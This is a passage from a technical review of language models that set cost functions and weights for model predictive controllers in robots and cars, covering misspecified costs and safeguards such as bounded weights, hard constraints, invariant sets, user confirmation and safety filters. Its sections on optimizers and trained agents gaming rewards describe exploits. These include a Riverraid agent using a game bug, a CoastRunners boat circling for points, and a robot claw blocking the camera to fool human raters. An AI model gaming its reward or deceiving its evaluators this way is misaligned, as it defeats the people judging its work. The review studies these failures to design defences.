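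The adjusted controller scored 42% better overall than the fixed one. Nearly all of this gain came from going down stairs, because a small gain going up stairs roughly cancelled a small loss on the block. The fixed settings were evidently a poor match for going down stairs. An engineer might have achieved a similar gain with a second set of weights for descent, but the study didn't test this.

The robot also stops while it waits for Qwen-Plus to respond. This is reasonable for a slow robot in an empty building, but a car in traffic can't stop to wait.

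### Choosing a manoeuvre instead of weights

A language model can also choose what the car should do and leave other software to build the entire cost function. In *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving*, Atsuta, Honda and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o an overhead view of a simulated highway and had it choose whether the car should move left, stay in its lane or move right. A program called MPC Builder then assembled the cost function and constraints for that manoeuvre from six ready-made parts.

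If a lane change isn't yet possible, MPC Builder adds the old and new costs together, keeps the old constraints and penalizes violations of the new ones. This gradually moves the car to a position where it can change lanes safely, for instance by slowing down until a gap opens. If that doesn't work within 50 planning steps, the car returns to its previous task and the system reports the rejection to GPT-4o. This is more careful than replacing the old costs with the new ones at once.

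The researchers told GPT-4o that the passengers were in a hurry and ran 30 simulated drives of 50 seconds each, all without a collision. GPT-4o chose to change lanes 133 times, and 9 of those choices would have broken the required safety distance. MPC Builder made it possible to carry out 7 of the 9 and rejected the other 2. When the researchers removed the safety instructions from the prompt, MPC Builder had to help with 52 of 158 lane changes, and the car still had no collisions.

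With a simple feedback controller in place of MPC, only 4 of the 30 drives avoided a collision. That controller doesn't plan around other vehicles, so the gap reflects the value of the planner more than the value of GPT-4o. The researchers also paused the simulation while GPT-4o generated its answer, so the tests don't show what would happen if traffic changed in the meantime.

*Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations* (2026) takes a similar approach with a smaller model. The model selects a strategy such as yielding, following cautiously or overtaking, and each strategy has its own prepared MPC settings. The car keeps its old settings until the model's output arrives.

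*Agentic MPC for Semantic Control System Resynthesis* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2026) gives the language model more freedom than ChatMPC does. It replaces ChatMPC's four classes with agents that read messages, observations of the road and outside information, then rewrite the controller's specification. In its driving example, the car adapts to a passenger's preferences and also gives way to emergency vehicles, which a passenger is unlikely to request.

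### Tests on real vehicles

The hardware tests are mostly demonstrations. *Hey Robot* tested a small wheeled robot on a series of instructions while four people walked around it and twelve cameras tracked its position. Baumann and colleagues had their model car move away from a wall on request, and reverse and continue after a crash. Gan and colleagues drove the real tracked robot over four indoor obstacles. None of these tests included a run with fixed weights for comparison.

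None of the results above comes from a full-size car. The fixed-weight planner that LanguageMPC outperformed had been tested on a real vehicle, but LanguageMPC drove only in simulation. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) does cite a 2024 field experiment on personalized driving with language models.

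## What an optimizer does with a wrong cost

A cost is misspecified when its best-scoring behaviour isn't what the person wanted. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified if the policy trained on it doesn't satisfy the user's expectations. A robot running under MPC has no finished policy to judge, because its optimizer looks for the best plan from the current state, within the horizon and according to its model of the physics. The same cost can therefore suit a robot that is standing still and be misspecified a second later, when the robot is moving fast or close to a person.

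### One metre at the wrong speed

Suppose a robot arm has to move its hand one metre. At a constant speed v, this takes 1/v seconds. The cost penalizes time with weight a and speed with weight b:

cost = a/v + b · v²

Going faster lowers the first term and raises the second. The cost is lowest where its slope, −a/v² + 2bv, is zero, so the best speed is:

v = ∛(a / 2b)

With equal weights, the best speed is 0.79 metres per second. If the language model makes a 1,000 times larger than b, the best speed is 7.9 metres per second. GPT-4o sometimes wrote weights that far apart in the CoRAL experiments. Because the best speed grows with the cube root of a/b, a thousandfold error makes the hand only ten times faster, but the hand then has a hundred times the energy when it hits something.

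If the language model leaves out the speed term, the cost a/v keeps falling as v rises, so only the motors' limits stop the hand from going faster. On an arm with a top speed of 2 metres per second, a ratio of 16 between the weights is enough for the optimizer to choose full speed. Above that ratio, a person watching the arm couldn't tell a badly wrong weight from a missing term.

The same movement can go wrong in other ways:

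| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The time weight is 1,000 times the speed weight | The best speed is 7.9 m/s instead of 0.79 |
| Missing term | Nothing penalizes speed | The hand moves as fast as the motors allow |
| Badly measured quantity | The speed term measures the hand, but the elbow is closer to a person | The elbow can swing fast while the hand moves slowly |
| Wrong scope | The speed term covers only the first half metre | The hand speeds up just before it arrives |
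| Wrong physical model | The simulated arm brakes harder than the real one | The hand starts to slow down too late and overshoots |

The first four rows follow *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which uses only three classes because it groups missing terms and badly measured quantities together as "ontological" errors. The table separates them because a missing term leaves nothing in the cost to restrain the optimizer. In the last row, the cost may be correct, but the optimizer applies it to a wrong prediction.

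Pan and colleagues wrote nine wrong rewards for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. Five of them led to policies that scored worse on the true reward as the policy networks grew. These five were one of the four rewards with wrong weights, three of the four with ontological errors, and the only one with an error of scope. This fits the speed example, where a wrong weight did less damage than a missing term, but nine rewards are too few to establish a general rule. One of the other three rewards with wrong weights, in Riverraid, also led to a lower true reward when training ran longer.

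### Why a forgotten quantity goes to its limit

Suppose a delivery robot has 100 watts to divide between driving and keeping its cargo cold, and the cost depends only on speed. If 20 watts are going to the cooling, moving one of them to the wheels lowers the cost. The same is true at 19 watts and at 18, so the optimizer keeps going until the cooling is off. It does this because cooling uses power that could make the robot faster, even though the cost doesn't penalize cold cargo.

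*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a physical constraint limits how much of everything there can be. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes. The paper's first theorem is that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

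Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually lowers the person's welfare below any chosen level, whichever attributes the designer included. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, and an attribute the objective omits must be able to fall far enough.

A robot arm fits this model only partly. An omitted quantity doesn't necessarily get worse if it doesn't trade off against anything in the cost. The colour of the cargo, for example, has no effect on speed. The motors and joints also limit how bad an omitted quantity can get, whereas the second theorem assumes no such limit. So the theory predicts the direction of the error better than its size. The worst result is warm cargo for the delivery robot and a movement at full speed for an arm working next to a person.

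Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can avoid the loss by updating the objective regularly, as long as the robot doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. That condition is hard to meet with a fast robot and a slow language model.

Listing every relevant quantity isn't complete protection either, because the objective can still combine them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this model to agents whose objectives include every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which such an objective can still be catastrophic.

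### The collision on the ramp

There is little evidence from controllers that were already running. Most of the cases come from simulation, and in the one that ended in a collision, the researchers created the mismatch deliberately.

In the ramp merge test from the driving study by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose the weights from a description of a car already in the lane, which included the words "No immediate collision risk is present." With these weights, the car hit a vehicle that didn't give way, even though the planner had a fixed penalty on plans with a collision probability above 5%.

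The researchers' explanation is that the description ruled out a collision, so the cost didn't give priority to collision risk. The weights can be worked out from the published ratings:

| | Cautious weights | Weights in the crash | Experts' default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable collision penalty | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | 1.24 | 3.08 | 2.2 |
| Collision weight divided by speed weight | 121 | 32 | 45 |

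The collision weight in the crash was the experts' default. It was low only compared with the cautious setting and the speed weight, which was 40% above its default. In the same study's other merge, the car with the very late passenger had a ratio of only 25 and twice the target speed, yet it completed its merge. The weights probably mattered, since the cautious ones kept the car safe on the same ramp, but they don't seem to be the whole explanation.

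The following two explanations are inferences. The fixed penalty depends on an estimate of where the other vehicles will go. If the car predicted that the other driver would make room, the estimated risk would have stayed below 5% and the penalty wouldn't have applied. Alternatively, the car may have been going so fast that every plan it sampled was above 5% by the time the danger appeared. The penalty is the same at 6% as at 90%, so it would have done little to distinguish risky plans from even riskier ones. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues don't report the estimated probabilities, which would help decide between these explanations.

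In either case, the weights suited a car that had finished merging, and the mistake was using them too early. GPT-4o-mini responded sensibly to a description that wasn't true yet, so a better language model given the same description might well have made the same choice. A system that gets its descriptions from a camera could make this mistake without anyone intending it.

Wrong weights have caused trouble in other running controllers too. For example, the simulated hand kept dropping its ball, and the real Go2 quadruped fell while stopping. The problem is older than language models, and in the quadruped's case people wrote the cost.

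### Plans that work only in the simulator

In *Language to Rewards*, the optimizer found high-scoring arm movements that Yu and colleagues describe as highly dynamic and beyond the capabilities of current hardware. None of the arm's reward terms measured speed, so the cost did not penalize fast movements.

Before the real-robot tests, the researchers added a residual for speed. It is zero when the hand moves at 0.3 metres per second or slower, and three times the hand's speed when it moves faster. A similar rule applies to the joints, and smaller terms penalize moving objects quickly or letting them shift in the gripper.

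This is a soft penalty, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose the new residual is squared and has a weight of 1, and the hand has to travel 40 centimetres to open a drawer. Each second the drawer stays closed adds 10 to the total cost. Moving at 0.6 metres per second instead of 0.3 saves 0.67 seconds, which reduces the drawer cost by 6.7 and adds a speed penalty of only 2.2. If no other term interferes, the optimizer will exceed the 0.3 limit.

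Yu and colleagues noticed the problem in simulation, and they don't report that a real arm attempted any of these movements. It still shows how a missing term and a wrong physical model can combine. A person wouldn't think to type "and stay within what your motors can do", and the cost wouldn't have needed a term for this if the simulator's motor limits had been accurate.

An optimizer that compares many plans can also end up choosing one whose cost its physics model underestimates. Suppose 900 careful plans would really cost 10 each, and the simulator's predictions for them are typically off by 0.1. Another 100 plans involve a hard, glancing contact and would really cost 12, but the predictions for them are typically off by 2. If the errors are random, follow a bell curve, and are as likely to be too high as too low, the lowest predicted cost will be about 7 among the risky plans and about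 9.7 among the careful ones. The optimizer will pick the risky plan, and the robot will incur a cost of 12 instead of 10.

The search favours plans for which the simulator is unreliable, even if those plans are worse on average. Testing more plans strengthens this bias because it creates more chances for an error that makes a plan look better than it is. Replanning corrects some of these mistakes, but it can't undo a jump or a single hard strike.

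Pan and colleagues saw something similar in training. In Riverraid, they rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they earned a high reward for doing nothing.

The same error can undermine a safety check. *When World Models Lie* (2026) studies robots that use a trained neural network to model physics. A safety filter can use that network to estimate whether a situation is safe, but if the network's predictions are wrong, the filter may overestimate safety when the robot is in danger. A filter that uses the same model as the planner is therefore a much weaker check than it appears, because both can miss the same danger.

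### Stronger optimizers

Pan and colleagues tested whether better optimization of a wrong reward leads to worse results. They trained policy networks of very different sizes. In the harmful cases, the larger networks generally earned more of the written reward and less of the true one.

In one simulation of a highway merge, the aim was to keep commutes short, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slowed the main road a little. Larger networks stopped these cars on the ramp, so the many vehicles on the main road no longer had to brake. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the ramp sat waiting.

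This change was sudden, as it was for four of the nine rewards. A slightly larger network behaved completely differently, so an engineer who had tested only smaller ones would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues also found lower true rewards in some tests with longer training, finer control over actions or better observations.

More optimization didn't always hurt. Apart from the agents that used the bug, larger networks in the low-shooting version of Riverraid flew better, survived longer and scored more points, and points were the true reward. The speed example suggests why the results vary. With weights of 1,000 to 1, an optimizer that tries only speeds up to 1 metre per second does little harm, while one that tries speeds up to 8 metres per second finds the dangerous answer. The wider search would be better if the cost were right.

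*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives an extreme example in which the state that scores best on the written objective is the worst one for people. With weak optimization, the likely outcomes vary widely, but as optimization gets stronger, they concentrate on that worst state.

#### When the cost agrees with people most of the time

Checking that the cost agrees with human judgement on ordinary behaviour is worthwhile, but it misses many failures of this kind. In most of Pan and colleagues' tests, the written and true rewards were positively correlated, yet several of the policies still scored badly on the true reward.

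Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define r as the correlation between the written and true rewards only in situations that a reference policy reaches. In other situations, the two rewards can differ by any amount, and a strong optimizer may reach those situations.

They prove a lower limit on how much the true reward changes when a new policy replaces the reference:

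change ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(D − G²)

G is the gain in the written reward, in standard deviations. D measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's.

With a fairly good correlation of 0.8 and a gain of 1 in the proxy reward, the true reward must improve by at least 0.2 if D is 2. If D is 5, the lower bound falls to −0.4, so the true reward could get worse despite the same proxy gain. If the new policy does things that the reference policy never did, the theorem gives no guarantee.

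For a walking robot, the reference might be the gaits that engineers watched while they tuned the cost. Their approval of those gaits is some evidence that the cost works for slightly faster walking, but very little evidence that it works for leaping.

All of these experiments trained policies in simulation, so expecting the same from an optimizer that plans while a robot is running is an extrapolation. Online planning is also complicated by the fact that a stronger optimizer may have a longer horizon. If the cost penalizes crashes, a longer horizon can make the robot safer because the total cost then includes crashes that would happen later.

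### Telling a wrong cost from a failed search

A robot can fail a task because the optimizer didn't find a good plan, rather than because it exploited the cost. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a cost that rewarded an open drawer but not reaching for the handle. The hand stayed idle and the cost stayed high, even though opening the drawer would have lowered the cost.

Exploitation looks different from other failures because the optimizer gets a good score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the reward was the game's score. The trained agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and circled there instead of finishing the race. Although it caught fire and hit other boats, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

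On a running robot, comparing the predicted cost with the measured one gives a first indication of what went wrong:

| What the log shows when a task fails | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Low predicted cost and low measured cost | The cost is wrong |
| Low predicted cost but high measured cost | The physical model is wrong |
| Persistently high predicted cost | The optimizer can't find a good plan, or the target is out of reach |

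One way to judge whether a cost is low or high is to score a recording of the task done well with the same cost function and compare. In the drawer example, a good recording ends with a cost near 0, while the waiting hand stays at 10, so the search failed. In the speed example, with weights of 1,000 to 1, the sensible speed of 0.79 metres per second has a cost of about 1,260, and the dangerous speed of 7.9 has a cost of 189. The fault here is in the cost function, which gives the dangerous speed the lower cost, and a better optimizer would only make that behaviour more certain.

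This comparison also handles a case that the table gets wrong. If the language model writes a target height of 3.0 metres for a small quadruped, the cost stays high whatever the robot does, which looks like a failed search. But with a weight of 10 on the height term, a proper stand at 0.30 metres has a cost of 27, and a jump has a lower cost at its highest point, so the mistake is in the cost function.

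When nobody has a good recording, repeated runs like those in the Language to Rewards tests can help distinguish a faulty program from an optimizer failure. If one program nearly always fails and another for the same task nearly always succeeds, the fault is probably in the first program. If a single program succeeds in some runs and fails in others, the optimizer is the more likely cause.

All of this depends on having a way to judge, independently of the cost, whether the task really failed. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot claw that researchers trained using people's ratings of short videos. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The raters saw a success, the score was good, and nothing in the log would have raised suspicion. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth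 easier to judge.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad behaviour without measuring the true reward, by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that performs acceptably. Each of the three detectors in their main results did poorly on at least one task, where it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

Predicting failures before the robot moves is also difficult. Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Learning to Probe LLM-Guided Controllers for Hallucinations via Conformally Regularized Prompt Sampling*, trained a model to predict from an MPC task's prompt how well the controller would perform with the weights a language model wrote. At first, its predictions explained about 13% of the variation in performance on new tasks. After 50 more trials, chosen to be as informative as possible, this rose to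 about 21%. The predictor used only the prompt, so a check that uses the weights might do better.

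## Limiting what the language model may change

In *Hey Robot!* (2024), Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini write a robot's entire cost function, but not change the constraints that prevented collisions. Baumann and colleagues kept a racing car's cost formula fixed, but let the language model change the limits on how fast the car drove and how hard it cornered. So the amount of code a model writes is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

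Engineers can place limits at every stage between the model's answer and the motors. Existing systems leave very different things open:

| System | What the language model may write | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Atsuta and colleagues, highway driving | The choice of manoeuvre | The cost terms and constraints for each manoeuvre |
| Yu and colleagues, quadruped and arm | Targets, and which terms are active | The weights and the list of terms |
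| Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, driving | Ratings that set six weights, and a target speed | The terms and the fixed penalty on risky plans |
| *Hey Robot!*, wheeled robot | Whole cost functions, ratings and targets | The collision constraints |
| Cicek and colleagues, arm | Whole cost functions, and the masses and friction the planner assumes | The joint controller |
| Ismail and colleagues, arm | Objectives and most constraints | Constraints on gripper height and speed |
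| Gan and colleagues, tracked robot | Weights, speed bounds, flipper gains and smoothing settings | The terms and the outer range of each parameter |
| Baumann and colleagues, racing car | Weights, limits on speed and acceleration, and the safety margin at the track's edge | The cost formula and the model of the car |

### Fixed terms and bounded weights

With a fixed list of terms, the language model can't write a term with the wrong sign, as GPT-4o-mini did with one that directed a robot to approach people instead of avoiding them. This protection works only if engineers have tested the terms and the list covers everything important, such as contact force.

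A fixed list makes some requests impossible, but it doesn't always reduce performance. On tasks that suited Lu and colleagues' list, GPT-5.6 Sol did better with the list than without it.

The numbers need limits too. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, a neural network produces an unrestricted number q for each weight, and this formula converts it:

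weight = (max − min)/2 · tanh(q) + (max + min)/2

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the weight stays in its allowed range whatever value of q the network produces. If the weight may lie between 1 and 5, a q of 0 gives 3, a q of 1 gives 4.52, and a q of 1,000 gives 5.

The minimum weight has to be above zero, because with a zero or negative weight the cost may have no single best plan, or it may keep falling without limit as the plan becomes more extreme.

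The smooth curve is useful because the network learns through small adjustments, although learning slows near the ends of the range, where the curve is almost flat. A language model that writes the weights as text doesn't need the curve. A program can replace 1,000 with 5, or it can reject the answer. Rejecting it also shows that something went wrong.

Bounds on weights limit the robot's behaviour only indirectly. In the earlier example of an arm that trades time against speed, the best speed was ∛(a/2b), where a is the time weight and b the speed weight. If both weights are kept between 0.5 and 2, the speed stays between 0.5 and 1.26 metres per second. If they can range from 0.1 to 10, as CoRAL's prompt recommends, the speed can reach 3.7 metres per second. An engineer should therefore test the combinations in which one weight is at its maximum and another at its minimum.

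A drawback of the narrow range is that no instruction can make this arm move faster than 1.26 metres per second, even in an empty room. Bounds on weights also do not limit targets, so a quadruped with sensible weights may still jump if its target height is 3.0 metres.

#### A rating of zero

For the 2026 driving system, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues define the ratings as whole numbers from 1 to 10, but their prompt tells GPT-4o-mini to use 0 to 10. They mention automatic validation of the answer but don't say whether it would reject a 0.

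A rating of 0 for collision risk would leave only the fixed penalty that applies when the risk is above 5%. The planner would then treat a plan with a 4.9% risk of collision the same as one with no risk.

Setting a minimum for the final collision weight, after the division, would protect better than forbidding a rating of 0. Suppose GPT-4o-mini rates collision risk 1 and everything else 10. The average rating is 8.5, so the collision weight is about 12 and a 4.9% risk of collision adds only 0.58 to the cost. The speed weight is 2.6. If the planner squares the speed error, removing an error of 1 metre per second lowers the cost by 2.6, which easily outweighs that risk.

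#### Limits on each change

Gan and colleagues also restrict how far the language model can move a parameter at once. Their program clips each proposed value to its permitted range, then limits how far it can be from the old value. It sets the parameter to a weighted average of the limited proposal (80%) and the old value (20%). It also checks that the values are consistent, for example that the minimum speed is below the maximum.

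Limiting how much each update can change the parameters prevents sudden jumps, but the published formula applies the same absolute limit, 0.18 by default, to every parameter. Taken literally, the formula would allow the weight on pitch to rise only from 15 to 15.14 in one update, while the weight on forward speed commands could rise from 0.001 to 0.145, which is 145 times its old value. The software may rescale the parameters first, but the paper doesn't mention this.

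The limit on changes and the mixing factor have the same symbols as two parameters that the language model may edit. The paper also uses these symbols for smoothing motor commands, so the editable parameters may be separate settings. If they are the same, the model could loosen the check in one update and make a larger change in the next, though the outer ranges would still apply.

### Hard constraints and soft penalties

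A hard constraint rules out a plan no matter how low its cost is. *Hey Robot!* used a planner that represented the robot and each person as circles and rejected any plan in which they overlapped. This rule applied even if GPT-4o-mini wrote a bad cost function. The robot had no collisions in 60 simulations, but a robot that collided in 5% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 60 without a collision.

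The constraint applies to the positions the planner predicts for people. The simulations assumed that each person would keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. Someone who walks at 1.5 metres per second and turns at a right angle will be 2.1 metres from the predicted position a second later. Replanning corrects the prediction, but the robot still needs enough room to react.

The constraint also prevented only contact, so GPT-4o-mini had to express a requested distance of 1.5 metres in the cost, and the robot kept less than that distance on average. An engineer could make the requested distance a constraint, but then a person standing in the middle of a narrow corridor could leave the robot with no permitted way past.

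When no plan satisfies every constraint, the problem is infeasible. Engineers often avoid this by letting the plan violate a constraint for a penalty. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* uses a penalty with one term proportional to the size of the violation and another proportional to its square.

These parts behave differently when the rest of the cost changes. Suppose a car can lower its cost, before any penalty, by 50 for every metre it goes past a boundary. With a proportional penalty of 100 per metre, crossing raises the total cost. If a language model multiplies the other weights by ten, each metre lowers the cost by 500, which exceeds the penalty, so crossing lowers the total cost.

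With only a squared penalty, the car always crosses a little. If each metre past the boundary lowers the cost by g and the penalty is L times the squared violation, the best violation is:

violation = g / 2L

For g = 50 and L = 500, the car goes 5 centimetres too far. Multiplying the other weights by ten increases this to 50 centimetres. A soft limit is therefore reliable only if the penalty is large compared with anything the model can write. In the weights-varying system, engineers tune the penalty weights together with the rest of the cost, so a new set of weights can also change how firmly the limits hold.

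#### When the model can edit the limits

Baumann and colleagues say the constraints in their MPC controller ensure safety, but the prompt lists several of those constraints as parameters the language model may change. The maximum lateral acceleration defaults to 10 and can be set anywhere from 0 to 20. The safety margin at the track's edge defaults to 0.45 and can be lowered to 0.

A car that takes a bend of radius R at speed v has a lateral acceleration of v²/R. On a bend with a radius of 2 metres, a limit of 10 metres per second squared allows a speed of 4.5 metres per second, and a limit of 20 allows 6.3. If the tyres can only provide 10, the faster plan still satisfies every constraint, but the car slides off the track.

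An instruction meant to make the car drive more smoothly can also be dangerous. One of the written hints for the model is to reduce jerkiness by setting the acceleration limits close to zero, including the lower limit, which determines how hard the car can brake. At 5 metres per second, the car can stop in 2.5 metres with the default braking limit of 5 metres per second squared. If the model lowers that limit to 0.5, the car needs 25 metres.

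Hints don't constrain the model's output. Another hint is to always set the maximum speed above the minimum. In a test on the real car, Qwen2.5 set both to 1.5 metres per second when the car was almost stationary. If the controller had strictly enforced these limits from the start, it would have had no feasible plan, because a car can't change speed instantly. The car did drive on, so the controller presumably allowed speeds outside the limits.

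The printed ranges also contain a mistake. The speed weight has a range of 0 to 2 but a default of 10, so a program that enforced the range would reject the default.

Letting a language model change a limit can be useful, for example when a passenger might want a car to stay below 50 kilometres per hour. The safer design has two limits, one that the model can adjust for comfort and an outer one that it can't edit. Gan and colleagues come fairly close to this design, since their model can change the tracked robot's speed bounds only within a range that engineers set.

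### A theorem that holds for any cost

Even a constraint that nobody can edit may fail if the robot reaches a state from which it can't avoid a violation. For example, a robot 10 centimetres from a wall will hit it if the robot is moving towards the wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at most at 4 metres per second squared, because it needs 50 centimetres to stop.

Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2021), in *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function*, prove that a controller can avoid such states whatever cost it is minimizing. They assume that the robot moves according to:

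next state = Ax + Bu + w

Here x is the state and u is the action. The known matrices A and B form a linear model, and w is the model's error, which always lies in a known, bounded set W.

The proof uses a set of safe states, Ω, and a simple backup controller that applies the action Kx, where K is a fixed matrix. The set has two properties:

- Every state in Ω respects the robot's limits, and so does the backup action there.
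- From any state in Ω, the backup action keeps the robot in Ω, whatever value w takes within W.

A set with these properties is a robust invariant set. The robot can stay in it forever, despite the errors in its model.

The planner is free to choose other actions, but its first planned step must satisfy:

Ax + Bu ∈ Ω ⊖ W

The symbol ⊖ means shrinking Ω by enough to allow for any w in W. If the predicted next state lies in this smaller set, the actual next state must lie in Ω. From any state in Ω, the backup action gives the planner at least one permitted choice for the following step. The same argument applies at each later step, so the robot never leaves Ω and the planner always has a feasible plan.

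For example, suppose a robot has to stay within 1 metre of the centre of a corridor. It can move sideways by up to 0.3 metres per step, and an unpredictable slip can add up to 0.1 metres in either direction. A backup action of −0.3 times the current position keeps the robot within the limit. From the edge, it moves the robot to 0.7 metres from the centre, or to 0.8 with the worst slip. Ω is then the whole corridor, from −1 to 1, and the planner has to aim for a position between −0.9 and 0.9.

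Suppose a language model writes a cost function that strongly rewards driving into the wall. However large the weight on that reward, the optimizer will set a target of 0.9 metres, and the worst slip will take the robot to 1.0 metres.

The proof doesn't depend on the cost function. Dogan and colleagues point out that the parameters after an update don't need to be related to those before it. Their example is a heating and ventilation system that learns how its occupants balance comfort against energy use, but the same argument applies to a cost function written by a language model. If the function is so badly written that the optimizer crashes, the controller can still apply the backup action.

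The assumptions are demanding for a robot:

- The first plan has to be feasible, and the controller must know the exact state.
- The linear model's errors must stay within W. If the slip in the corridor could reach 0.4 metres, more than the robot can correct in one step, no invariant set would exist.
- The permitted states must form a region with flat sides and no holes or dents. Staying between two walls fits this description, but passing a person on either the left or the right doesn't.
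- Somebody has to compute Ω, which becomes difficult for a robot with many joints.

Hard impacts are a particular problem for legged robots and robot hands, because a foot or finger that lands early can make w very large. The theorem also covers only the limits that engineers wrote down, so a robot could stay inside the corridor and still run over a cable that nobody had included in those limits.

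### Trying a cost before using it

A trial in simulation can detect problems that no constraint describes, such as a robot that keeps dropping its ball, but only in the situations the engineers chose to simulate.

Engineers can do this testing in advance and let the language model choose only from settings that passed. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* uses this approach, but with a neural network making the choice instead of a language model. For a simulated Volkswagen T7, an optimizer ran 450 iterations of tests and rejected any set of weights that broke the acceleration limits or let the car stray too far from its path. The researchers kept 26 sets, and the network picked a new one every 1.6 seconds.

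Before any training, the network's choices were almost arbitrary, yet the car followed its path about as well as with weights an expert had tuned. This shows that the safeguard limits the harm from poor choices, but the untrained network used only some of the 26 sets, so the result doesn't cover the whole catalogue.

The catalogue limits what a person can ask for. Its sets of weights balance staying close to the path against staying close to the target speed, so it may contain nothing suitable for a passenger who feels dizzy. Engineers also have to adjust the weights again if they change the model of the car.

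Testing new cost functions is riskier on a real machine. Hirt, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *Stability-informed Bayesian Optimization for MPC Cost Function Learning*, searched for a cost function, part of it a neural network, that would balance a simulated double pendulum. They checked whether the lowest achievable cost kept falling as the pendulum moved, which is a standard sign of stability. The search penalized cost functions that failed this check but could still try them, so some trials could be unstable.

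The same group changed this in Hirt, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2024), in *Safe and Stable Closed-Loop Learning for Neural-Network-Supported Model Predictive Control*. The new method predicts a safety score for each candidate from earlier trials, and it tries the candidate only if:

predicted score − β · uncertainty > 0

With β = 2, a candidate with a predicted score of 0.3 passes if its uncertainty is 0.1 but fails if its uncertainty is 0.2. With this test, each trial is safe with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

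This guarantee requires some cost functions already known to be safe, and a statistical model whose uncertainty estimates aren't too low. The method would suit a language model that makes small changes to familiar weights. An entirely new cost function would be unlike anything in the earlier trials, so the uncertainty would be high and the method would usually reject it.

### Asking the person to confirm

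With user confirmation, a new cost doesn't take effect until the user agrees to it. This works well against misunderstandings because the user knows what they meant.

In one test by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, a passenger asked the car to be "super fast". This request produced a proposed target speed of 15 metres per second and a collision weight about 32 times the speed weight. Before these settings reached the planner, the passenger rejected them and asked the car to stay safe in the heavy traffic. GPT-4o-mini then reduced the target to 12 metres per second and raised the collision weight to 64 times the speed weight.

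Asking passengers to confirm a cost function can also make it riskier. Another passenger, who was late, rejected the first proposal and asked to go faster. The target speed rose from 15 to 20 metres per second, and the collision weight fell from 39 to 28 times the speed weight. According to the new summary, the car would "still keep an eye on safety".

GPT-4o-mini writes both the summary and the ratings, so the same mistake can affect both. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not be faithful, and they let the passenger correct the car while it is driving. These corrections should help with hard braking, which a passenger can feel. They are less useful if the accepted collision risk rises from 1% to 4%, because most drives will seem the same.

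Adding the target speed to the summary would better inform the passenger, but a passenger cannot accept a risk on behalf of other people, such as a cyclist in the next lane. This is a good reason not to let a passenger's approval loosen a safety limit.

### Planning with doubts about the cost

Under the limits described so far, the planner treats the cost function as correct. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot instead treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and rely on it less in situations the designer didn't have in mind.

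The method considers many possible true rewards. For each one, it estimates how likely the designer would have been to write the reward they did:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is the true reward the robot would earn in the designer's test situations if it followed the written reward. β is how good the designer is at choosing a reward. A possible true reward becomes more likely if the written one would have led to good behaviour in those tests.

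Suppose a designer tested a delivery robot only on dry floors, and the robot now has to decide whether to take an icy shortcut. The tests contain no evidence about ice, so the shortcut's true cost relative to the longer route could plausibly be −2, because it saves time, or 50, because the robot falls. A risk-averse planner compares the worst plausible outcomes and takes the longer route.

In small simulated grid worlds, this approach helped an agent avoid dangerous terrain that the designer's reward had left out. But a cautious robot may also refuse to cross a harmless new carpet, and it can be cautious about ice only if it can tell ice from an ordinary floor.

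A planner can store each cost with the conditions it was written for. This suits costs from language models because the model is often given a description of the situation. In the ramp-merge collision, GPT-4o-mini wrote weights for a car with a clear lane ahead. If the planner had stored that condition with the weights, it could have flagged them as unreliable when another vehicle appeared.

### Safety filters and reachability checks

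A safety filter ignores the cost and checks the action that is about to reach the motors. If the action is safe, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, it finds the closest action that is safe:

minimize ‖u − u_planned‖², subject to Ax + Bu ∈ Ω ⊖ W

The filter applies the condition from the invariant-set theorem after planning. If the robot in the corridor is at 0.8 metres and the planner calls for a movement of 0.3 metres towards the wall, the filter reduces the movement to 0.1 metres. The filter can also limit movements chosen by a trained policy or by an optimizer such as MPPI, whose averaged plan may match none of its samples.

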